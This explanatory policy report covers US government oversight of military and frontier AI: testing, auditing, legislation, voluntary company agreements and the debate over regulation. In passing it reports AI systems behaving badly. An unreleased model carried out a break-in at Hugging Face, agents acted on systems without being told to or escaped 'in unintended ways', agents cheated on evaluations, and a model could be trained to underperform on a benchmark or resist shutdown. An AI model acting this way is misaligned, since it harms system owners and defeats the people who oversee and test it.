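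The Pentagon has a mixed record of following GAO's earlier advice. GAO closed one recommendation from 2022 after the CDAO published a new AI strategy in November 2023, but two others were still open in May 2026. Under the first, the department would define who does what when its organisations work together on AI. Under the second, it would put someone in charge of identifying its AI workforce and set a timeline, since GAO (2023) had found that the Pentagon could not fully say who its AI workers were. GAO has now suggested that Congress order the department to act on both, which usually means that the auditors doubt it will act on recommendations alone.

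In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". If he is right, the empty posts also slow adoption, because troops hesitate to rely on a system when nobody can tell them where it fails.

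### How testers examine an AI system

Testing an AI system before the military fields it usually involves these stages:

1. Engineers run the model on data that it did not see in training. They count missed targets and false alarms separately, because the two have different consequences.
2. They make the conditions harder, with bad weather, damaged sensors and tricks that an enemy might use, such as decoys.
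3. They connect the model to the rest of the system and check that data arrives on time and that operators can interrupt or switch it off.
4. Ordinary troops use the system in realistic missions. This stage, called operational testing, can reveal that people trust the software too much or don't understand its warnings.
5. After fielding, staff compare its results with what actually happened and retest it when the software or the setting changes.

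A high score in the first stage can be misleading. Suppose software finds 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flags only 1% of other vehicles. In an area with 10 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles, it will flag nine or ten launchers and about 100 other vehicles. More than nine out of ten alerts will be wrong, so the people checking them need enough time to do it properly.

Rare failures take a long time to rule out. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. A new version of the model may fail in different ways, so testers can't rely on the old result alone. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. That is enough time for automated tests on stored data, but seldom enough for trials with troops.

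Contractors and the services' own test teams do most of the testing. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation sets policy for them, oversees tests of major weapons and reports the results to Congress. Its independence matters because a service that has spent years on a weapon has a strong interest in seeing it pass.

Better methods can make testing faster. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies did not fully follow the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly. Those companies bring in testers early, test in short cycles, use digital copies of the product and regularly ask users for feedback. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The findings support Hegseth's complaint that military testing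 is too slow, but GAO recommended improving the testing rather than cutting it.

### The cuts to the independent testing office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The office had 94 staff at the time, so the order cut it by about half (Military Times, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*, 2025). The cut was deeper relative to the 126 civilian posts the office was authorized to have. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

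A GAO report of 30 June 2026 examined the effects of the cuts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had overseen between 237 and 266 programmes for several years, but the number fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. But the remaining staff told GAO they had more weapons to cover, often in fields they did not know well.

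Fast-track programmes have the least independent oversight. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them, yet by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Its staff warned that the services could use fast-track routes to avoid legally required tests. GAO describes a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with unrecorded faults. It did not confirm any such case, but having fewer testers would make one harder to find.

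In 2026 the office also took its annual reports off its public website. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is plausible, because a language model can quickly collect small facts from thousands of pages. But the reports had been public for years, so a serious adversary probably already has the old ones. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation in August. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress. A version without the most sensitive details would meet the security concern and still let outside experts find mistakes.

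### Inspectors general, lawyers and civil liberties officers

The Pentagon's inspector general audits programmes, investigates misconduct and reports to the Secretary and Congress. In a 2020 audit of AI projects, the inspector general found that some military teams and contractors did not consistently enforce strong passwords or watch their networks for unusual activity. Audits can uncover problems that managers have missed or hidden, but they often come after the system is in use.

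The inspector general's independence has limits. The Secretary can stop an audit involving sensitive operations or intelligence, but must then explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were illegal, but did not reinstate the officials.

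Military lawyers review a new weapon before the Pentagon fields it. They ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, whether troops can aim it at a military target, and whether a treaty bans it. For a weapon that uses AI, the lawyers need test results to judge whether it can be aimed properly, so weak testing weakens the legal review. Software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon, so it may never get this review.

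Lawyers also advise commanders on particular strikes, but they usually work from the same intelligence, so an outdated entry like the one for the Minab school can mislead them too. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. There is no public evidence that the dismissals changed legal advice on AI, though they may have made other lawyers more cautious about objecting.

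Technical officials inside the services can also act as a check. The Army's chief technology officer found that a battlefield communications system from Anduril, Palantir and other companies was a "black box" in which the Army could not control who had access to what. The Army now says it has dealt with the problem, according to Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025). Toh worries that the military will have less reason to build this kind of expertise if it licenses systems such as Maven rather than owning them.

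Privacy and civil liberties officers in the Pentagon and the main intelligence agencies advise their leaders, handle complaints and report to Congress, but they can't veto a system. An outside body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reviews counter-terrorism programmes, but Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum.

### New duties for the intelligence agencies

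Congress gave the intelligence agencies their own rules in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Section 6602, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), requires each agency to have a chief AI officer. The agency's head must track how well its AI performs, including how safe, fair and lawful it is. By 18 December 2026, officials must identify AI systems that several agencies could share. Sharing saves work, but one undetected fault could then affect several agencies.

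Section 6603 requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official whom the Director of National Intelligence chooses, to set testing standards "in proportion to risk". The standards must cover common uses, including translation and recognising objects in images. The agencies must also have standards for the secure computers on which they test models before buying them. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, the community's AI policies also apply, as far as possible, to public models that agencies run on classified networks, so they should cover a general-purpose chatbot even if an intelligence agency did not build it.

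Toh points out that a model used for translation could make an innocent person look like a threat and overlook a real one if it misses context, especially in languages other than English. An average accuracy score could hide these errors if testers don't measure each language separately.

Toh called the two sections "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's guidance under NSM-25, which listed specific risks and required cost-benefit assessments, independent evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. Those safeguards ended with NSM-25 in June 2026, but the thinner rules have lasted longer because they are in a statute, which Trump can't rescind. Their main weakness is enforcement, since neither section sets a deadline for the testing standards or requires agencies to publish their results.

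The director's office also has fewer people. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that the acting director removed about 50 staff within days in June. It is unclear whether any of them worked on AI standards.

### Section 1533 and its deadlines

Section 1533 of the same act is the broadest check that Congress has placed on the Pentagon's AI. It orders the department to form a cross-functional team under the CDAO, with members from the services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and several central offices. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models that covers performance standards, test procedures, security rules and compliance with ethical principles. Models that could do more harm should get a closer assessment. The team must also set up a process for reviewing and approving new uses of AI. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026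 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), spreads the work over several years.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name lead organisations for different uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Team closes; another office takes over |

The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four tasks. This clause doesn't require it to report a missed deadline, so Congress has to ask about delays.

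Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year. The last assessment deadline falls just over two years after the law's passage in December 2025. If a supplier releases a major model every four months, the Pentagon could go through six generations in that time. An assessment finished in late 2027 might describe a model that troops had already stopped using.

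The long timetable is easier to defend for the framework than for the assessments, because a good test method can outlast any one model. Assessors could rerun a fixed set of tasks on each new version and reserve the slower trials for large changes or dangerous uses. The law also directs the team to write procedures for using other agencies' assessments, which would avoid some repeated testing. But until the framework exists, the Pentagon will add models under Hegseth's 30-day rule without a common standard for judging them. Congress could have asked for a simple interim version within six months and a fuller one later.

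The law also leaves out systems with fewer than 500 users a year and systems still in research that the Pentagon has not deployed. The user limit keeps assessors from spending their time on minor office tools, but the number of users is a poor guide to danger. GenAI.mil, with more than a million users, meets the threshold, while a tool that helps 40 specialists choose targets would be exempt from the mandatory assessment, even if its mistakes could kill many people. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The team could still cover such systems in its general guidelines, and Congress could close the gap by requiring assessment of any system that helps select targets or control weapons, regardless of how many people use it.

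Putting the CDAO in charge gives the team access and technical knowledge. But the CDAO is under pressure to deliver AI quickly, so outside checks by GAO and the testing office are more important.

### Contract terms for "unbiased" AI

The administration has focused much of its own effort on the political neutrality of AI models. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that met his standards for truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", and contract templates on "unbiased" AI followed in October 2026. The White House budget office had already told agencies what to collect from suppliers of language models, including usage policies, descriptions of the system and its data, and a way for users to give feedback, according to *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026). The office also warned agencies against demanding sensitive technical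 information.

These documents could help with the Air Force's complaint about secretive suppliers, but they don't replace testing. A model can be politically neutral and still mistake a fuel lorry for a missile launcher. Toh fears that companies will test less for bias against minorities to satisfy Trump's order, which would make their models less accurate. The order allows exceptions for national security, so its effect on military systems may be small.

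### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress does not appear to have finished the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 by early December 2026. The House and Senate have their own versions, and leaders of the two armed services committees normally negotiate a joint text that both chambers then pass. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades. If it does not pass this one before its term ends on 3 January, the new Congress will have to start again.

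The versions differ most on how much of the policy on autonomous weapons to put into law. In an early draft, the House Armed Services Committee also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the department, and a framework for deploying new models quickly. Incident reports would let one unit learn from another's near miss.

Other proposals go further. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill in June, the U.S. Senate's *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which would apply to the whole department. A House amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted that month, covers loss of control, including AI systems that resist shutdown, as well as domestic surveillance and gaps in human override. Members file many amendments that never become law, so these proposals are better evidence of what some Democrats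 want than of what Congress will pass.

### What the new majorities can demand

Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, so in January 2027 they will have new majorities in Congress and choose the committee chairs. Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, would normally be next in line to lead it. On 21 September he, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they were increasingly worried that agencies had put rapid adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. As members of the minority, they could send letters but could not require a reply.

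Committee chairs decide which hearings to hold and which witnesses to call, and can issue subpoenas with their committee's support. They can also ask GAO for new reviews, including one of targeting tools that have too few users to fall under section 1533. Early in the year they could ask whether the section 1533 team exists, whether Hegseth has rewritten Directive 3000.09, and why the testing reports are no longer public. The AI Futures Steering Committee's report is due on 31 January.

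Congress has more leverage through money than through hearings. It can pay for more testers and set a minimum size for the testing office by law. It can also withhold funds until the Pentagon hands over what it has asked for. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, a Republican Congress withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the department gave the armed services committees video of its strikes on boats.

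Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats will need Republican votes for lasting rules. They won some Republican votes in committee in June for the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons. Congress can issue subpoenas without the president's signature, but a department that resists one can keep the dispute in court for months or years, and may have replaced the AI system in question by then.

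## What oversight does the government have of frontier AI companies?

Congress can withhold money from the Pentagon, but federal officials have much less control over the companies that build its AI models. No federal law requires a company to let the government test a frontier model before release, and no agency has clear legal authority to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous one. Officials depend on what companies agree to share and on safety promises that six companies made at the White House in September 2026.

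The government had more power over AI companies under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required them to share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

A small office in the Commerce Department does much of the government's testing of commercial models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. This autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes technical standards and does not regulate AI companies.

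Companies give the center access to their models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Neither announcement included Meta.

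Developers often give the center versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. A normal model may refuse to help design a pathogen, and testers then learn that the safeguard worked on that request but not what the model could have done. With the safeguards off, testers can see what a thief would get from stolen weights, or what a user might get by getting around the refusals.

The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, which matter most for weapons. Only someone who knows the secret answer can tell whether a model has correctly answered a question about nuclear weapon design, for example. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the center convenes. But the center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives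 it the lead only on "unclassified evaluations". In June Trump gave the NSA the main classified test of models' hacking ability.

The same page says the center should concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples do not include loss of control, but the wording does not exclude it, and the center's researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

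The center has few resources for this work. It has 20 to 30 full-time employees and has received $30 million in total since 2024, according to the America First Policy Institute. The institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asks Congress to give the center $50 million to $100 million a year and to establish it in law, since a later administration could otherwise close it or change its mission.

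In November the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. According to the story, which La Nación also ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, one director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. The center's budget is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart.

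The center did publish some work over the summer, since its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. But anyone can download that model, so the center could test it without any company's permission. The assessment is therefore weak evidence of how the center would handle bad news about an American developer.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the President could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published reports, outsiders would struggle to tell whether findings had been softened.

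### The 30-day window

Trump set up the current system for testing new models in an executive order of 2 June 2026. The system is much milder than some ideas officials had discussed. Some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made vetting mandatory.

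By May the plan was voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, called him to object, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). OpenAI supported the draft, according to a source in Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. Some in the industry wanted the period cut to 14 days, and the final order set it at 30.

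Under the text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process works roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA director decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability and consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
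4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include operators of critical infrastructure, who could then fix weaknesses before attackers get the model.
5. The developer decides when to release the model. The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance.

If the NSA found at the third step that a model could shut down power grids, it could warn the developer and the grid operators, but the order would give it no power to delay the release. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so unusual skill at biology would not qualify a model. Sacks said the order was meant only for models with a major jump in hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, not for every new version, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

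A larger gap is that a check before release does not cover what a company does with a model while building and testing it. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the July break-in at Hugging Face.

The White House does not appear to have published the detailed rules of its voluntary framework. It finalised the framework in August, after a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. It makes sense to keep the benchmark itself secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on it and an enemy could learn what the NSA worries about. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on who gets access, for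 how long and under what protections.

### What the Bureau of Emerging Threats does

Secretary of State Marco Rubio created the Bureau of Emerging Threats in his 2025 reorganisation of the State Department. The bureau is meant to anticipate and respond to foreign adversaries' use of advanced technology, including AI, as a weapon. The America First Policy Institute reports that the bureau has five divisions, which cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. It also works closely with the department's intelligence bureau.

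The bureau could, for example, tell other agencies how Iran or North Korea is using an American model, but its stated mission gives it no power to inspect the company that built the model. Little about its current work is public. A predecessor from 2021 was meant to have 80 staff and a budget of $20.8 million, and the institute estimates that the present bureau is smaller. Congress has not established the present bureau by law, so a later Secretary could abolish it in a reorganisation.

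### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and two Palantir executives attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir all supply the Pentagon.

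The signatories promised "four layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying them out, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What each company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use; ensure that they do not hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
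| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors; see that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January to review compliance |

Unlike the June order, the Accord requires the companies' controls to operate during training and to address models that get into other systems "in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that three of the six signatories had recently disclosed such incidents.

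Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". A legal duty needs a source, such as a statute or an enforceable contract, and a consequence for breaking it. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that the Accord creates no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. A company that ignored it would risk its reputation and perhaps the President's goodwill. That goodwill matters a lot to companies that want federal contracts, but its value depends on who is President and how he or she feels about the company.

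The promises could still have some indirect legal effect. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive. The agency would have a much weaker case against a company that hired an undemanding auditor and described the audit accurately.

### Who would judge compliance?

For now, the companies would mostly judge for themselves whether they had kept their promises. A board committee at each company is supposed to review this, using reports from company staff and from an auditor the company has chosen. The committee must be independent, but the published text does not define "independent" or require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

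The administration has not said how it will monitor the Accord, according to the Associated Press. At the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but named no members. The Super Intelligence Force helped set the December dates but has no known power to enforce them.

AI companies choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits. But US public companies must follow common accounting rules, publish the auditor's opinion and use an audit firm that a federal oversight board can inspect and punish. AI auditors have no equivalent rules or overseer. The Associated Press also notes that AI companies can limit what evaluators see and stop using them altogether.

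The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for their controls, so at first an auditor may have little to measure the controls against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal rules published in June. The plan reads as a list of duties, but its audits, tests for severe risks and conditions on government purchases all need groundwork that it does not spell out.

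Evaluators are still working out parts of that groundwork. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older tests of AI agents measured only the result, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, so a tester has to examine every step. An auditor under the Accord would also need access to records of each step.

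### The dispute over going further

In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei called for a law that would replace much of this voluntary system. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

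The waiting period and the power over training would cover work inside companies that the June order does not. They would also be the hardest parts to enforce, because officials would have to judge how dangerous a model would be before it exists, or find out how a company's engineers are using a model that nobody outside the company has seen. This is presumably why Amodei wants evaluators on the premises.

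Axios reported in December that Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by keeping out their competitors. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for auditors and get through a 90-day delay more easily than a start-up can. The concern is reasonable, and a law could reduce the problem by applying only to developers with the most capable models. But companies can also capture policy by stopping rules. In May, Musk and Zuckerberg, who both run large AI developers, helped persuade the White House to drop an order that would have applied to their companies.

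Sacks had earlier argued that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public, according to Lexington Institute's *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order Impacts AI*. Anthropic did so that spring, but the next company with such a model might not, particularly if a rival is about to release one.

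Trump thinks existing law is enough. In September, he promised to look for "BAD" in the industry using the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System", as quoted by MeriTalk. In his June order, he told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law generally requires prosecutors to prove that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, so it is easier to apply to a criminal who uses an AI agent than to a company whose agents attack someone without being instructed to. Civil suits don't always require proof of intent, but they usually come after the damage is done.

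Senator Mark Warner said in October that the administration had "resisted meaningful safeguards without offering a serious alternative" for addressing the national security risks of powerful AI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, called the June order a step in the right direction but wants the government to be able to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

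Some of the pressure comes from inside the companies. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The list of signatories had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, when a GitHub user copied it on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026). The signatories know the technology well, and many would probably lose money if development slowed, which makes their request more credible. But they are a self-selected group, so the letter isn't good evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

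Others object to blocking powers because they distrust the government more than the companies. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, saw value in early testing but warned that an opaque process could let an administration use security as a pretext to hold back a model for political reasons. His comments appeared in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, and he made them before seeing the final text. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly feared that officials could use such measures against companies in conflict with the administration.

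The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic makes this fear hard to dismiss, since a federal judge found that officials had punished the company for its speech. A power to block training would give officials a far stronger way to punish a company than a supply chain label does. Congress could limit the danger by writing the grounds for blocking a model into law, setting a short time limit, requiring written reasons and letting the company appeal quickly to a court. The secret framework has few such protections, although a company can decline to take part.

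### Customer, promoter and overseer

The government buys AI models from the same companies whose success it promotes and whose products it is supposed to check for dangers. Four of the six companies that signed the Accord also signed the Pentagon's May agreements on using AI on classified networks. Trump has said of the industry that "we will cherish it, help it, and watch over it". The Commerce Department's center tests American models for dangers and is also tasked with opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

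These roles can conflict. An agency that relies on a model every day has a reason not to find a fault that would force it to stop using the model. A President who measures success by the lead over China may not welcome a report that the leading American model is unsafe. Officials who control contracts can punish a company that complains about them, so companies may agree in public to things they resist in private, or the reverse. Emil Michael holds two of these roles through his posts at the Pentagon and on the Super Intelligence Force.

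Some proposals would deepen the conflict between helping AI companies and overseeing them. The America First Policy Institute wants the Commerce center to act as a "front door" where companies can ask for help with deregulation or with foreign rivals that copy their models, while the same staff would still test those companies' models. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the agency in 1974, partly because critics thought it was neglecting safety.

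Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice raised another concern with the Associated Press. Clayton and Michael come from intelligence and defence, and he thinks the administration is therefore treating model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion. He worries that privacy, civil rights and consumer protection get less attention as a result, and that the public does not hear the reasons for decisions.

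The administration replies that partnership works better than control. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) contrasts Biden's "top-down" approach with working "hand-in-hand" with industry. Companies that expect help rather than fines will show officials their unreleased models and admit weaknesses instead of responding through lawyers. They also know much more about their models than any agency with 30 staff could find out alone.

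There is evidence for this. Companies have given the center models with the safeguards removed, which few would share with a hostile regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and the NSA was able to act on the warning, though it also reportedly asked the companies to pause the research.

But the government gets from a partnership only what the company knows and chooses to share. OpenAI did not know that its agents were active on government websites until outside researchers found them. The government can also lose access if its relationship with a company deteriorates or the company's finances change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept the outputs of powerful AI on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify.

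The government can also have both information and power. Federal bank examiners work inside the largest American banks, see confidential records and talk to managers every day, and their agencies can still order a bank to stop a dangerous practice. Banks share a great deal with them, partly because they have to. The arrangement has its own failures. Examiners who spend years in one bank can come to see things its way, and several large banks got into serious trouble in 2008 while examiners were working inside them. Evaluators inside AI companies would face the same temptation, and many would probably hope to work for those companies later, at several times a federal salary.
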